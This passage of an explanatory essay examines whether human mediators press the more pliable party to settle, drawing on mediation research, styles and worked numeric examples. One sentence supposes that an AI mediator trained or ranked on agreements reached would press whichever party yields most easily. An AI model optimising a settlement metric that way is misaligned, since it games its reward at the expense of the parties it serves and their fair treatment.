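# Do mediators press the more pliable party to settle, and would AI mediators do the same?

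## What mediators do and what it means to press a party

Mediation is negotiation with the help of a neutral person, the mediator. The people in a dispute have usually failed to end it by talking to each other, and the mediator works with them together or separately until they agree or give up. Divorcing parents use mediation to settle who looks after the children and when, unions and employers use it over contracts, and governments use it to stop wars. Courts send lawsuits to mediation in the hope of avoiding a trial. By the mid-1990s most American courts had set up programmes for resolving civil cases without a trial, and mediation quickly became by far the most popular method in them, according to Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010) in *Essentials of Mediation*, a set of extracts from their law-school textbook.

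A mediator does not decide the dispute, unlike a judge, who hears both sides and rules, or an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties usually agree in advance to accept. Wissler's (2017) review of the research for the American Bar Association, *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, left out arbitration because arbitrators decide the outcome. Many courts order people to attend mediation, but as Nelle argued in *Making Mediation Mandatory*, the parties remain free to refuse every offer. Mediators use the term self-determination for the parties' freedom to decide whether to settle and on what terms. Their ethics codes pair it with impartiality, which means favouring neither party.

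A judge can rule against a party who refuses to compromise, but a mediator needs that party's agreement. A stubborn party can therefore block a settlement, and if the case is to settle, the concessions may well have to come from the other side.

### How a mediation runs

A legal mediation usually starts before anyone meets, with phone calls in which the mediator asks the lawyers who will attend and what has prevented a deal. Everyone then meets in one room for an opening session, where the lawyers argue the case and the parties may get to speak. This stage is in decline in several American states, partly because litigators ask mediators to cut it short. Most commercial mediators then put the parties in separate rooms and go back and forth with questions, arguments and offers. A private meeting between the mediator and one party is called a caucus. When the dispute is about money, the parties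 spend most of their time apart. Family mediators usually avoid caucuses and keep both people in the room.

Mediation ends in either a settlement, which is an agreement that closes the dispute whether or not anyone is happy with it, or an impasse, which is no agreement. Impasse is fairly common. Folberg and colleagues report a study of civil disputes between people with a prior relationship, in which 27% of the mediations ended in impasse.

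In a caucus, a party may hint to the mediator at flexibility it would never show an opponent. The textbook suggests questions for drawing out these hints, such as "What if I could get them down to $150,000; would that be acceptable?" The mediator may become the only person who knows which side can still concede more, and neither side can hear how hard the mediator is pressing the other.

In one of the textbook's cases, a man with broken bones from a car accident had lost $6,000 out of pocket. His inexperienced lawyer demanded $1.2 million, and the insurer's adjuster refused to respond to such a high demand. In caucus the lawyer admitted that he could be flexible, and it emerged that the client wanted far less. The mediator asked them for a much lower figure. She offered to tell the adjuster that they had come down only because she wanted both sides to get to the point, and that they expected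 the same in return. The case settled three hours later for $27,500.

To know which side really conceded more, one would have to know the worst terms each would have accepted, which parties guard closely. Measured from the opening positions, the injured man gave up $1,172,500 and the insurer $27,500, but his $1.2 million demand was never serious.

### What each side would settle for

Negotiation teachers call those worst terms the reservation point. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, defines it as the point at which a party's best alternative to a deal becomes preferable to negotiating further. In a lawsuit, that alternative is usually a trial. If there are terms both sides would accept, the range between their reservation points is the zone of agreement.

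Russell Korobkin gives an example in a passage that Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010) reprint in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*. Goliath is suing David for battery and thinks he has a 75% chance of winning $100,000, so a trial is worth $75,000 to him on average. But a trial would be expensive and stressful, and he might lose, so he would accept $50,000 today. Suppose we add that David would pay up to $80,000 to avoid the trial. Any settlement between $50,000 and $80,000 would then suit both of them better than going to court.

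A case counts the same toward the settlement rate, the share of mediated cases that end in agreement, whether the mediator gets the parties to settle at $52,000 or $78,000.

Reservation points also vary with the person. Korobkin adds that if Goliath badly wanted a jury to recognise his grievance in public, he might hold out for $85,000 on the same facts and law. David would pay at most $80,000, so there would be no bargaining zone, and as Rowe notes, the parties would not settle unless a reservation point changed.

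A mediator can try to change one. Say she persuades the first Goliath that his chance of winning is 50% rather than 75%. The trial is now worth $50,000 to him, and if he still subtracts $25,000 for cost and risk, he will accept $25,000. Korobkin points out that litigants tend to overrate their own cases, so she may have saved him from a bad gamble. But if his first estimate was right, she may have cost him as much as $25,000, and the settlement would look the same to an outsider.

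### Three styles of mediating

Pressing a party means doing anything to get it to lower its demands or accept terms, such as criticising its case or warning it about what will happen if the talks fail. Mediators differ in how much they press and how openly.

Most of the vocabulary for these differences goes back to Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, who sorted mediators on a grid. One of its axes runs from facilitative, where the mediator helps the parties do their own negotiating, to evaluative, where the mediator assesses things for them. Researchers often add a pressing style. The differences are easiest to hear in what a mediator might say to Goliath in caucus:

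- Facilitative: "Tell me what you think the important facts are. What would you need from David to put this behind you?"
- Evaluative: "Juries around here rarely give more than $60,000 for an injury like yours, and your main witness has a problem with dates."
- Pressing: "You'd be a fool to turn this down. If you walk out tonight, that money is gone."

Evaluating a case is hard to separate from pressing a party, since telling someone that a jury will not like their witness is also a good way to get them to lower their demand. Folberg and colleagues advise mediators to frame such opinions as predictions about a court and not to share their own views of what is fair, because otherwise the listener will conclude that the mediator has taken sides. An American Bar Association (ABA) task force on mediation quality observed that a large share of lawyers and parties in civil cases expect this kind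 of analysis, while many others disapprove of it.

Few mediators stick to one style. Golann (2000), in *Variations in Mediation*, describes a project that filmed seven professional mediators working on role-played disputes with lawyers and law professors. The organisers had looked for mediators who favoured a particular approach, but nobody they contacted would admit to having one. On film, the mediators changed approach constantly, even within a single caucus. Golann therefore rates single remarks, on a scale from open questions through scepticism to opinions delivered with emotion, and treats "You're crazy to reject that offer" as more forceful than a mild doubt about what a jury might think. This seems better than sorting mediators into types, and others have reached a similar view. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a blog post from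 25 years after the grid appeared, calls the facilitative and evaluative models very misleading and counts Riskin among the grid's critics.

Still, the labels correspond to differences in settlement rates. *The effects of neutral, evaluative, and pressing mediator strategies* (Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin, 2011) compared 100 civil mediations. Mediators who stayed neutral, giving no opinions and not trying to shift anyone's position, got agreement 28% of the time, compared with 69% for evaluative mediators and 57% for pressing mediators. The two more assertive strategies left the parties modestly less satisfied when they produced many agreements. Mediators may choose their approach to suit the case, so style may not explain all of these differences, but a mediator who wanted a high settlement rate would have little reason to stay neutral.

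### Pressing whom?

Complaints about pressure often run together four different things.

A mediator can press both sides by telling each privately that its case is weaker than it thinks. She can also press one side more, spending an hour on the more powerful party's witness and five minutes on the other's. Uneven pressure can be fair, because one side's settlement figure may be less realistic. In the car accident case, the mediator asked the injured man to move first, and it is hard to see what else would have restarted the talks.

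The mediator can also press the more pliable side, the one that moves more under the same pressure, whatever the reason. Or she can press the weaker side, the one that has less money, information, force or standing, or more to lose if there is no agreement.

Weakness often makes people pliable. Nelle describes a defendant who drags out a case because the plaintiff probably cannot keep up a long lawsuit. That plaintiff will take a poor offer to avoid running out of money before the case ends.

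The more pliable party can be the stronger one. Suppose a former employee is suing a large company over unpaid commission. The company has good lawyers and could fight for years, but another $40,000 is trivial to it and its managers want the case closed this month. The employee has a new job and is angry enough to wait. A mediator looking for concessions will find them at the company, even though it is by far the stronger party.

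Folberg and colleagues describe a real case in which a state trooper ran a stop sign while chasing a drunk driver and killed a 17-year-old boy. The boy's family sued. The state thought it could win, but it made an offer and then a larger one, while the family refused to name a figure. A mediation session seems to have changed the family's position. They spoke to the trooper about their son, and he told them how awful he felt. Two weeks later they accepted the state's offer.

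Research on pressing rarely separates the four. According to Wissler, the "pressing" style in the work of Wall and colleagues meant pushing parties hard to change their positions, "especially with a bias for or against one side." The 57% agreement rate for that style therefore combines mediators who pressed every party with mediators who pressed one, and it cannot show which one they pressed.

### Why so little is known

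Mediation is confidential and hard to study. Wissler reports that mediators and parties are often reluctant to let researchers watch or record sessions, and that lawyers often refuse to let researchers survey their clients. Programme administrators also hesitate to assign cases at random, she reports, although that would be the clearest way to learn what a technique does. Her task force found 47 usable studies spanning four decades. Much of the other research looks only at the outcomes of mediation and not at what happens during the session.

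The remaining sources of evidence are all partial. Observers can hear which party a mediator presses, but perhaps only when the mediator doesn't mind being watched. Parties who answer surveys know what the mediator said in their own room but can only guess what the mediator said in the other. Court records show whether a case ended but not who gave way. Simulations let researchers hold the dispute constant, but they leave out the grief, grudges and unpaid bills that make real people give in.

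Even good observation does not separate cause from effect. Zubek and colleagues found in a 1992 study, summarised by Wissler, that community mediators who pressed harder got fewer settlements. They attributed this to stubborn parties, who had both provoked the pressure and blocked the deal.

### The charge against mediators

People have long disagreed about whether mediators should press parties at all. Nelle calls pressure to settle fundamentally incompatible with mediation because it destroys the free consent on which the result rests. Kenneth Kressel and colleagues, whom Golann quotes, concluded from the research that "most mediators regard pressure tactics as an essential ingredient of their kit bag." In *Mediation's dirty little secret*, the lawyer James Coben writes that mediators routinely manipulate and deceive people to get settlements, and that sophisticated clients expect this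 while unsophisticated ones "are not so lucky."

A more specific charge is that mediators push whichever side gives way most easily, and accommodate the side that won't, because they are judged on how often they settle cases. Training slides for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2019) put a deal-maker's reputation, meaning settlement rate and return business, at the top of a list of mediators' motives. A mediator with that motive gains little from spending hours on a party who will not move. If being judged on settlements is the cause, an AI mediator that developers train or rank on agreements reached should pick up the same habit, though it might not if the cause is fees, vanity or tiredness.

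There are three main views of how mediators come to press a party. One is that a mediator's job is to find where the parties can move, because a settlement can only come from there. Another is that the party with room to move is usually the one in no position to refuse, so the pressure falls on the weaker party. The third is that mediators guide the talk toward the outcome they think fair, without openly imposing it, and press whoever stands in the way.

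These views lead to different results in the case of the company with the unpaid commission. A mediator who presses whichever party is more willing to move gets the company to pay more. If the mediator instead presses the weaker party, the employee faces the pressure, even though the company would be easier to move. A mediator who steers the parties toward a particular settlement first has to decide what the commission was worth.

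## The view that finding movement is the mediator's job

For *Mediation in the World of Commercial Dispute Litigation*, Trueman interviewed 43 litigators from the Baltimore and Washington area, 19 mediators, and 10 people who manage claims for insurers and other large institutions. A senior insurance adjuster summed up the settlement-minded view of mediation: "Concessions are necessary; otherwise why mediate?" On this view, the mediator will get most of the concessions from whichever side has more room to move, and she is not wrong to do so.

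### The case for it

The argument starts from Korobkin's point that litigants overrate their own cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Best Practice for Mediators*, a guide to closing deals, says this happens because lawyers and clients spend months or years preparing, rehearsing their side until they take it for fact. Often each side puts its own chance of winning at 75%, and they cannot both be right. None of the lawyers Trueman interviewed admitted to being overconfident.

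In the earlier example of Goliath's $100,000 claim against David, each man might think he has a 75% chance of winning, and a trial might cost each of them $15,000. Goliath would expect $75,000 less his costs, so he would take nothing under $60,000. David would expect to lose $25,000 on average, plus his costs, so he would pay at most $40,000. They would go to trial and spend $30,000 between them. If the true odds were even, any settlement between $35,000 and $65,000 would have suited both men better. A mediator who persuades both men that the odds are even makes any settlement in that range acceptable to them.

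The mediator may also be able to win agreement to a figure that neither man would accept from the other, because people value an offer less when it comes from an opponent. Most lawsuits settle eventually. In Defense News' *What can we do to get the most out of mediation?* (2025), a former judicial officer who now mediates recalls many cases that clearly should have settled but came back to court after a failed mediation.

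The rest of the argument depends on the right to refuse. McCarthy's *Mediator misconduct* quotes a note to Florida's rules for mediators, which says that a mediator goes too far when her conduct compromises the parties' "basic right to agree or not to agree." A settlement-minded mediator would say that anything short of this is persuasion and that a party who dislikes the terms can leave, so she may seek concessions from whichever party will make them.

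A concession also doesn't always hurt the side that makes it. The American Arbitration Association gives the example of a fired employee who demands a large sum but also wants a neutral reference, which an employer may give far more readily than money. A mediator has to look for such trades. ADR Services (2026), in a profile of the judge-turned-mediator James Reilly, says he meets each side separately at the start and listens for answers to several questions, including "Where is the flexibility?"

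### What labour mediators said they did

Labour mediators were describing much the same method half a century ago. For *The Mediator's Taxonomy of People in Mediation*, Kolb (1977) interviewed ten of them and watched two mediations. Five worked for the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the American government's agency for labour disputes, four for a state agency and one privately. They wanted to get a "package" moving, a set of trades in which both sides step back from their last positions. To do that, they had to know where each side would really settle, but they could not ask directly. Kolb quotes a 1968 magazine profile of a well-known mediator: "The dirtiest question you can ask in bargaining is what will you settle for?" The way around this was to ask every other question and work out the answer from what remained.

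These mediators classified negotiators largely by how well they worked with a mediator toward a compromise. They liked professionals, who knew they would have to compromise and told the mediator something close to their true position. With professionals on both sides, one mediator expected "a fair shake, midway between the parties' positions."

Inexperienced negotiators took more work. One new group of union leaders had gone through 20 other contracts, asked members which provisions they wanted, and arrived with 120 demands. Mediators tried to lower their expectations gently, telling such negotiators that this contract was not the end of the world and that they could win more in the next one.

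The "hard hats", lawyers whom employers hired for their skill at keeping unions out, were the hardest to move. They often opened by offering little or no wage increase, and they meant it. One head of a school committee played cards during the caucuses. The union is usually the side asking for change, so an employer that concedes nothing keeps what it has.

Still, when the mediators thought someone's refusal to move was irrational, some of them brought in outside parties to put pressure on that person. They accepted other refusals as sensible, for instance when there was no money or when a union negotiator's political position was at risk. This counts somewhat against the charge that mediators accommodate the immovable side, though ten mediators' accounts of their own work are weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

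Kolb then sat in on mediations at one state agency and one federal field office, and published her account as *The Mediators* (1983). She called the state mediators deal-makers because they worked out settlement terms themselves and pushed the parties toward them. The federal mediators were orchestrators, who managed the exchange between the two sides and left more of the terms to the parties. She thought the agencies' histories and the way each introduced new mediators to the job might best explain the difference. If so, hunting for concessions is partly a habit that mediators pick up from colleagues, and they can do the job with less of it than its defenders suggest.

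### Trashing, bashing and darkest thoughts

Mediators in civil lawsuits can be much rougher. Alfini (1991), in *Trashing, Bashing, and Hashing It Out*, named three styles among Florida's court mediators. Trashers tear apart each side's legal case, usually in caucus, until both propose more realistic figures. Bashers spend little time on the law and press both sides to move from their current offers until they agree on a figure in between. Mediators who hash it out let the parties talk to each other and do more of the bargaining themselves.

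Trashers and bashers work on both sides, but bashing seems likely to hurt whoever opened reasonably. If a claim is worth $50,000 and the plaintiff asks for $60,000 while the defendant offers $10,000, the halfway point is $35,000, which is $15,000 less than the claim is worth. Opponents may also exploit a reasonable opening. Some of the mediators Trueman interviewed said they had seen reasonable demands met with overly competitive responses.

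Judges who mediate have extra influence because parties take their predictions about a court seriously. In *Think your darkest thoughts and blacken them*, Burns (2001) studied acting and former judges as they mediated large damages claims. The judges used their knowledge of the law to criticise each side's case and made the risks and costs of failing to settle look worse than the parties had supposed. Burns also wrote a book on this kind of mediation, which has a chapter on "concession-seeking".

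Lawyers sometimes want the mediator to press their own clients. Lawyers told Trueman that they bring in retired judges to readjust unrealistic expectations on either side, and one said he needed a good mediator "to help me and my clients save face." The client may not know that the lawyer welcomes the pressure.

A mediator can criticise both cases without pressing both sides equally. Golann attributed the differences between his filmed mediators less to their own inclinations than to the tactics and personalities of the people they were dealing with. So a mediator who doesn't want to favour anyone could easily press one side harder, just because the people on each side respond differently.

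### Why the parties did not mind more

James Wall and Suzanne Chan-Serafin wanted to know why parties were not more dissatisfied with assertive mediators, so they read the transcripts of 50 civil mediations in which an assertive mediator had got an agreement. *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* (Graham, 2014) reprints their summary, which lists four tactics.

The mediators in *To Be A Mediator*, a study of how mediators present themselves, established their legitimacy, which mattered because they had no power to compel anybody. One labour mediator said, "I have to show that I won't be kidded." This mediator gave each side a detailed account of the talks with the other, so that neither would think the mediator was just a messenger.

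They also switched between assertive and neutral approaches from round to round. A mediator might tell Goliath in one round that his main witness is weak, then in the next just carry an offer and ask what he thinks of it.

The mediators nudged the parties toward settlement with what the researchers call a ratchet, after the mechanism that turns only one way. If Goliath drops from $90,000 to $80,000, the mediator treats $80,000 as the new starting point and asks Goliath to come down a little further, and nobody mentions $90,000 again.

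Finally, they lowered the parties' aspirations. Someone who hoped for $80,000 in the morning but expects $45,000 by mid-afternoon may be pleased to settle for $50,000.

The last tactic makes a party's satisfaction a poor test of whether the mediator treated them fairly, because the mediator helped set the standard by which they judge the result. All 50 cases also ended in agreement, so the sample excludes people who felt the same pressure and walked out. The ratchet works only once a party has made a first concession that the mediator can lock in. A mediator who uses it evenhandedly in both rooms will therefore probably get more from the pliable side than from a party who stays at the opening figure.

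Mediators may get too much credit and too much blame. In The Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations* (2009), Wall and Chan-Serafin reported that they could not detect any effect of mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between styles that Wall and colleagues found two years later. When the pair reread their transcripts, they found 27 cases in which the mediator's behaviour had made no difference. Ten stalled at once, for example because the plaintiff refused to concede anything. In the other 17, the two sides moved ahead quickly on their own. Parties may therefore find movement without a mediator's help, and a mediator cannot always get them to move.

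### Does the right to refuse excuse unequal pressure?

In the example where David and Goliath each put their chances at 75%, Goliath wanted at least $60,000 and David would pay at most $40,000. The mediator can get a deal by correcting only one of them. If she persuades only Goliath that the odds are even, he will accept $35,000, and the case can settle between $35,000 and $40,000. If she persuades only David, he will pay up to $65,000, and the case can settle between $60,000 and $65,000. The price differs by about $25,000 depending on whom she persuades. A mediator who cared only about her settlement rate would work on whichever man was more inclined to listen.

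Suppose she presses Goliath and he accepts $38,000. He is free to refuse but has no good reason to, since at even odds a trial would leave him with $35,000 on average. Settling saves the two men $30,000 in costs, and David keeps $27,000 of that. The right to refuse protects Goliath from terms worse than a trial, provided that the mediator describes the odds correctly, but it does not protect his share of the savings. He cannot object to the unequal pressure, because he never hears how gently she treats David.

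A powerful party that refuses to settle can leave the mediation, but it may still have to deal with the dispute. In a lawsuit, as Golann points out, either side may be able to force the other into court and run up its costs.

The settlement-minded mediator can reasonably reply that equal pressure on unequal demands would itself be unfair. Suppose this time that Goliath correctly thinks the odds are even, while David is 90% sure of winning. Goliath would take $35,000 and David would pay at most $25,000. If the mediator lowers each man's confidence by 20 percentage points, Goliath will accept as little as $15,000 and David will pay up to $45,000. The middle of that range is $30,000, when it ought to be $50,000, so Goliath loses out even though he judged the odds correctly. If she instead puts all the pressure on David and brings him to even odds, the range is again $35,000 to $65,000.

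Mediators disagree about how far to take this. *Evaluative Versus Facilitative Mediation* (Alfini, 1997) records a Florida panel on the subject, which Alfini chaired. He asked the panel to imagine a tenant withholding rent over an unsafe apartment, and a mediator who knows that the judge is unsympathetic to landlords. Jeffrey Stempel, a law professor, thought the mediator would go too far by announcing the judge's leaning at the start, but that mentioning it could be useful later if both sides had unrealistic hopes of the judge. Cheryl McDonald, who taught mediation, said that a remark that sounds like a nudge in a joint session becomes more of a push in caucus. Alfini then asked the panel to suppose that the mediator told the landlord he was bound to lose and had "better give a little bit." Lela Love, who ran a mediation clinic, answered that this compromised the mediator's neutrality because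 it so clearly favoured the tenant.

Love is right that voicing the prediction favours the tenant, but if the prediction is correct, silence favours the landlord, who will go on bargaining as though he had a good case. The reply about unequal demands seems sound, but it assumes the mediator can tell whose expectations are wrong. She often hears two well-rehearsed stories and has no trial to check them against.

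This view also justifies less than settlement-minded mediators need. It supports pressing each side according to how unrealistic it is, not how readily it gives way. With the union that brought 120 demands, the two were much the same, because the list was unrealistic and the leaders might drop items once someone had explained how bargaining worked. The school committee head who played cards had at least as much to learn, but he was not going to learn it, so a mediator who wanted a signed contract had to get the concessions from the union or find somebody outside the room who could pressure him.

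## The view that pressure falls on the party least able to refuse

Critics of mediation argue that a mediator who seeks concessions will usually get them from the party least able to refuse, such as a claimant who is behind on the rent. Mediators joke about this themselves. In *Patterns of Bias in Mediation*, which draws on his work mediating labour and environmental disputes, Honeyman (1985) repeats a well-known definition of a mediator as someone who reasons politely with both sides until he knows which is weaker, and then "jumps on that one with both feet."

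### What money does to a settlement

*Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss, is about settlement in general and says little about mediators. It compares settling a lawsuit to plea bargaining. Fiss thought people who favour settlement pictured two neighbours of roughly equal strength who had quarrelled and called in a stranger. He had in mind more unequal disputes, such as a worker suing a large corporation over an injury, or a member of a racial minority suing a police department over brutality. In such cases, he argued, the terms depend on what each side can afford as well as on who would win in court.

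A poorer party may not be able to gather and analyse the information it needs to predict the result of a trial. It may need the money at once, and so accept less than it would get by waiting. Or it may be unable to pay for the lawsuit, including the expenses a richer opponent can force on it through procedures such as discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence.

Fiss argued that the poor bear the cost of a trial even when they settle, though people often defend settlement as sparing them that cost. Suppose again that Goliath has an even chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost him $15,000, so he would accept $35,000. If David can drag the case out until it would cost Goliath $40,000, Goliath will accept $10,000. Goliath never spends the $40,000, but David can deduct it from his offer because he knows Goliath would have to spend it if they didn't settle.

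Fiss accepted that a rich defendant is sometimes as anxious to settle as a poor plaintiff, but he doubted that this happens often. He also doubted that contingent fees make the two sides equal. Under these fees, a lawyer takes a share of the winnings instead of charging by the hour, so a poor plaintiff depends on how much a lawyer is willing to invest in the case.

He added that lawyers may agree to settlements that suit them better than they suit their clients. Honeyman describes how this can happen in mediation, where a negotiator often talks to the mediator out of the client's hearing and can use the mediator as cover for a deal that serves his own interests. The most pliable person in a caucus may therefore be the lawyer, while the client bears the loss from the concession.

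### Bargaining over a divorce

The inequality Fiss described exists before the mediator arrives, because poverty has lowered the amount one party will accept. Critics of divorce mediation added an account of how the mediator then behaves.

The most influential of them was Trina Grillo, a law professor who published *The Mediation Alternative* in 1991. Frenkel (2021) notes in *The Grillo Effect at Thirty* that others had worried about women in mediation before her, but she was writing just as family courts across the United States were adopting it. Part of her argument is about what the mediator lets people say. She describes a mother, Linda, who had raised her son Kenny more or less alone for most of his first three years. Kenny's father, Jerry, broke their arrangement by keeping him from Thanksgiving until Christmas, and sent him to an unlicensed day care where the teacher used corporal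 punishment. When Linda brought this up in mediation, the mediator told her that the past was not up for discussion and that she had to learn to give up control. Kenny then spent alternate months with each parent. After a year, Linda was so worried about him that she let Jerry have custody, because she expected the mediator to side with Jerry again if she asked for custody herself.

Bryan (1992), in *Killing Us Softly*, retells this story and notes that custody law still tended to favour the parent who had done most of the caring. If so, a rule against discussing the past took away Linda's best argument without weakening Jerry's case. This is one mother's account of one mediator, but it shows how a rule that sounds neutral can make one party easier to pressure into settling.

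Bryan's own argument also covers money. She reports that American wives earned on average 26% of their family's income in 1980, and that about half of married women still had no paid job several years later. A spouse with a good income can hire advisers and can more credibly threaten to end the talks or drag them out. Bryan also gives psychological reasons why wives may do worse. For example, women tended to expect less than men for the same work, and negotiators who expect less tend to get less.

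Suppose a wife opens by asking for a fair share of her husband's pension, he refuses, and the mediator urges them both to compromise. Bryan observes that the husband could end the argument just as easily by agreeing, but that a mediator intent on compromise doesn't notice this. If the same urging moves the wife further than the husband, she gives up part of her fair share even though the mediator has treated them alike.

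Bryan does not think the usual safeguards help much. A mediator can make sure that both spouses get time to speak, but a wife may talk more than her husband and still defer to a few words from him. Finding out why someone is giving way also takes time. In three court programmes that Bryan cites, custody mediation averaged 2.3 hours in Connecticut, 3 in Los Angeles and 4.3 in Minnesota, while two private mediators needed about six hours to work out which couples were ready to mediate.

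The economic part of this argument is stronger than the psychological part, which relies on studies of American men and women from the 1970s and 1980s. Bryan acknowledges that other researchers had trouble replicating one of these studies, on women's reluctance to compete with men. Even if the averages were sound, a mediator could not use them to tell which of two particular spouses will give way first.

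### How a mediator could end up pressing one side

A mediator with no wish to favour anybody could still end up pressing one party harder if four things are true.

The mediator gains from agreement. Her fees or reputation may depend on it, and Honeyman mentions the need to show progress to colleagues and to the agency that appointed her.

Mediators' time and effort are limited, and Honeyman thinks this leads them to look for the first settlement both sides will accept instead of the best one. He says negotiators sometimes meet again afterwards and change the terms to suit both of them better.

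The parties differ in how much they concede under the same pressure, because one may be poorer, more tired, more open to argument or afraid of the other.

The mediator's reward does not depend on which party conceded. A party who got a poor deal may not realise it because, as Bryan points out, mediation is private and she cannot easily compare her terms with other people's.

If all this is true, the mediator gets the most for her time by pressing the more pliable party. She can do this without knowing which party is weaker, by continuing to press whichever one responds.

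### A worked example

Suppose a claimant will take no less than $60,000 and a respondent will pay no more than $50,000. An hour of pressure on the claimant lowers that minimum by $4,000, while an hour of pressure on the respondent raises his maximum by $1,000. The mediator has three hours to close the $10,000 gap.

| How the mediator spends her time | Hours with claimant | Hours with respondent | Claimant's minimum | Respondent's maximum | Result |
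|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses only the claimant | 2.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Settles at 50 |
| Splits three hours equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 54 | 51.5 | No deal |
| Splits four hours equally | 2 | 2 | 52 | 52 | Settles at 52 |
| Gets equal concessions | 1.25 | 5 | 55 | 55 | Settles at 55 |
| Presses only the respondent | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | Settles at 60 |

With three hours she has almost no choice. Even if she uses all the time, she can spend only 40 minutes on the respondent, and the case then settles at about 50.7. Equal concessions would take six and a quarter hours.

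Each extra hour with the respondent gains the claimant 1. It also saves the mediator 15 minutes in the claimant's room, so the mediation runs 45 minutes longer. A mediator with a free week would have time for this, and her settlement rate would give her no reason to prefer 50 to 55. Only the deadline and the settlement rate together push her toward pressing the claimant.

The example assumes that the claimant keeps conceding at the same pace, but people usually concede more slowly as they go on. Suppose that each hour with the claimant brings half as much movement as the one before (4, then 2, then 1), while the respondent still moves by 1 an hour. After two hours the claimant is at 54, and a third hour would bring no more movement than an hour with the respondent. The mediator can now switch rooms without slowing progress. Four hours with the respondent bring him up to 54 as well, and the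 case settles there after six hours. Diminishing returns therefore spread the pressure and get the claimant a better price, provided there is time. With only three hours, the case would not settle however the mediator divided them.

Changing the mediator's incentives would also change her choice. Suppose an agreement earns her 10 points, and she loses a point for every unit by which one side's concession exceeds the other's. Pressing only the claimant produces concessions of 10 and 0, which earns her nothing. Splitting four hours equally produces concessions of 8 and 2, which earns her 4 points, and equal concessions earn her the full 10. She now has a reason to spend time with the respondent and to ask for a longer session. But a harsher penalty could backfire. If she lost two points per unit, every deal she could reach in three hours would score below zero, and she would do better to let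 the talks fail.

The penalty also depends on knowing each side's true limit. Somebody would have to measure the concessions, probably from the opening offers. The parties would soon learn to open with more extreme offers, like the injured man's $1.2 million.

Whether the mediator has wronged the claimant depends on whether 60 was reasonable, because she does the same thing for the same two and a half hours either way. If the claim was worth 60, the claimant has lost 10 because the respondent was harder to move. If it was worth 50, only the claimant was unrealistic, and the mediator was right to press the claimant. The respondent would then have paid 2 too much in a settlement at 52 after four even-handed hours, and a penalty for unequal concessions would have encouraged the mediator to seek even more from him.

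Nothing in the example makes the claimant the weaker party, either. The side that moves by 4 an hour could just as well be the large company that owed the commission. The critics must also assume that pliable parties are usually the weaker ones. Fiss and Bryan give good reason to expect this when one side urgently needs money, but less when both sides can wait.

Where this view is true, a poor claimant can lose twice. Someone who could afford a trial might have held out for 70, so the claimant is already 10 worse off because of poverty before the mediation starts. The claimant then loses more by conceding quickly because the rent is due. A mediator who divided her efforts fairly would make up for only the second loss.

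### Compared with what?

Fiss conceded that trials also favour richer parties, who can present their cases better, but he pointed out that a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outside organisations to take part. He expected these measures to make only a small difference. He thought it mattered more that courts at least try to resist the effects of wealth, which are accepted as part of bargaining. That is a fair point about the purpose of courts, but it does little to help a claimant who cannot afford to go to trial.

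Most disputes would settle even without a mediator, so it may be fairer to compare mediation with ordinary negotiation. Bryan makes this comparison because lawyers were settling more than 90% of divorces. She argues that a wife does better when her own lawyer bargains for her on the basis of her legal rights, though she accepts that divorce law itself still left women worse off.

Her comparison is less persuasive if lawyers also take part in the mediation. *Lawyers Mediation and the Management of Divorce Practice* objects that critics such as Bryan and Grillo, and many supporters of mediation, assume that lawyers are largely absent from it. A wife with her lawyer present should be harder to talk out of a pension, unless the lawyer is also eager to finish the case.

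Honeyman goes further and claims that mediation helps the weaker party more than the stronger one. In front of a mediator, he says, nobody wants to defend a position on the basis of power alone, so the stronger party starts giving reasons based on law, morality or common sense, and the weaker party has a chance in that kind of argument. He cites an account of Cold War disarmament talks in which Western delegates felt that the presence of neutral countries had made the Communist negotiators argue more reasonably.

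Honeyman also answers the joke about jumping on the weaker side. He says that by the time a mediator becomes that aggressive, the stronger party has already made its concessions or said which ones it would make as part of a full settlement. In the worked example, the respondent's 50 might be up from 20 that morning, and a critic who watched only the last three hours would miss that increase.

This is possible, but Honeyman offers no figures, and the disarmament talks are a poor guide to a caucus because the delegates were arguing in front of other governments. A company in a private room has to satisfy only the mediator, who may not want to spend an hour arguing. Honeyman also reports that stronger parties in American labour disputes willingly ask for mediation because they expect the mediator to "knock some sense into the other fellows." They would be unlikely to expect this if mediation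 usually hurt them more than their opponents. But he also says that mediators have to recognise differences in power, because otherwise stronger parties would get little out of mediation and would soon avoid it, and critics could cite this in support of their own case.

Another defence is that settlement can give people things a court would not order. Welsh (2001), in *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation*, attributes this argument to the law professor Carrie Menkel-Meadow, who thinks the wider choice of remedies can make settlements more just than judgments. It would help a weaker party who wanted an apology more than money. But Welsh also reports that surprisingly few settlements in court-connected civil mediation contain anything creative, or even anything other than money. When the parties are arguing only about a sum, the mediator can't improve the terms for one side without making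 them worse for the other.

Another objection is that the pliable party may have asked for too much. A claimant may come down from 60 to 50 because the mediator found a mistake in the damages calculation, rather than because the rent is due. A mediator could often tell the difference by asking why the claimant came down, but wanting a high settlement rate gives her no reason to ask.

Some mediators do question one-sided concessions. In a divorce case that Bryan describes, a mother agreed to take 15% of the couple's assets. The mediators suspected that she was giving up money to keep sole custody of their younger child. They also doubted that a court would accept the division, so they refused to approve it. The couple were displeased but eventually agreed that she would get 36%.

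## The view that mediators steer toward the outcome they think fair

In Bryan's example, both spouses had accepted a deal that gave the mother a 15% share, but the mediators refused to approve it. If they had cared only about their settlement rate, they would have written it up.

Under the third view of mediation, their refusal is normal. If mediators steer toward the result they think fair, they may well press the stronger or more stubborn party.

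Some mediators have more or less admitted that they steer toward the outcome they think fair. Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, quote John Haynes, who wrote in an early book on divorce mediation that a mediator works "within a value context" and may have to strengthen the weaker spouse. Marian Roberts, in a textbook they also cite, distinguished running a session impartially from being neutral about its result. Yet she thought mediators had a duty to spot "patently unjust" settlements and advise the weaker party to reject them.

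### Thirteen minutes about two houses

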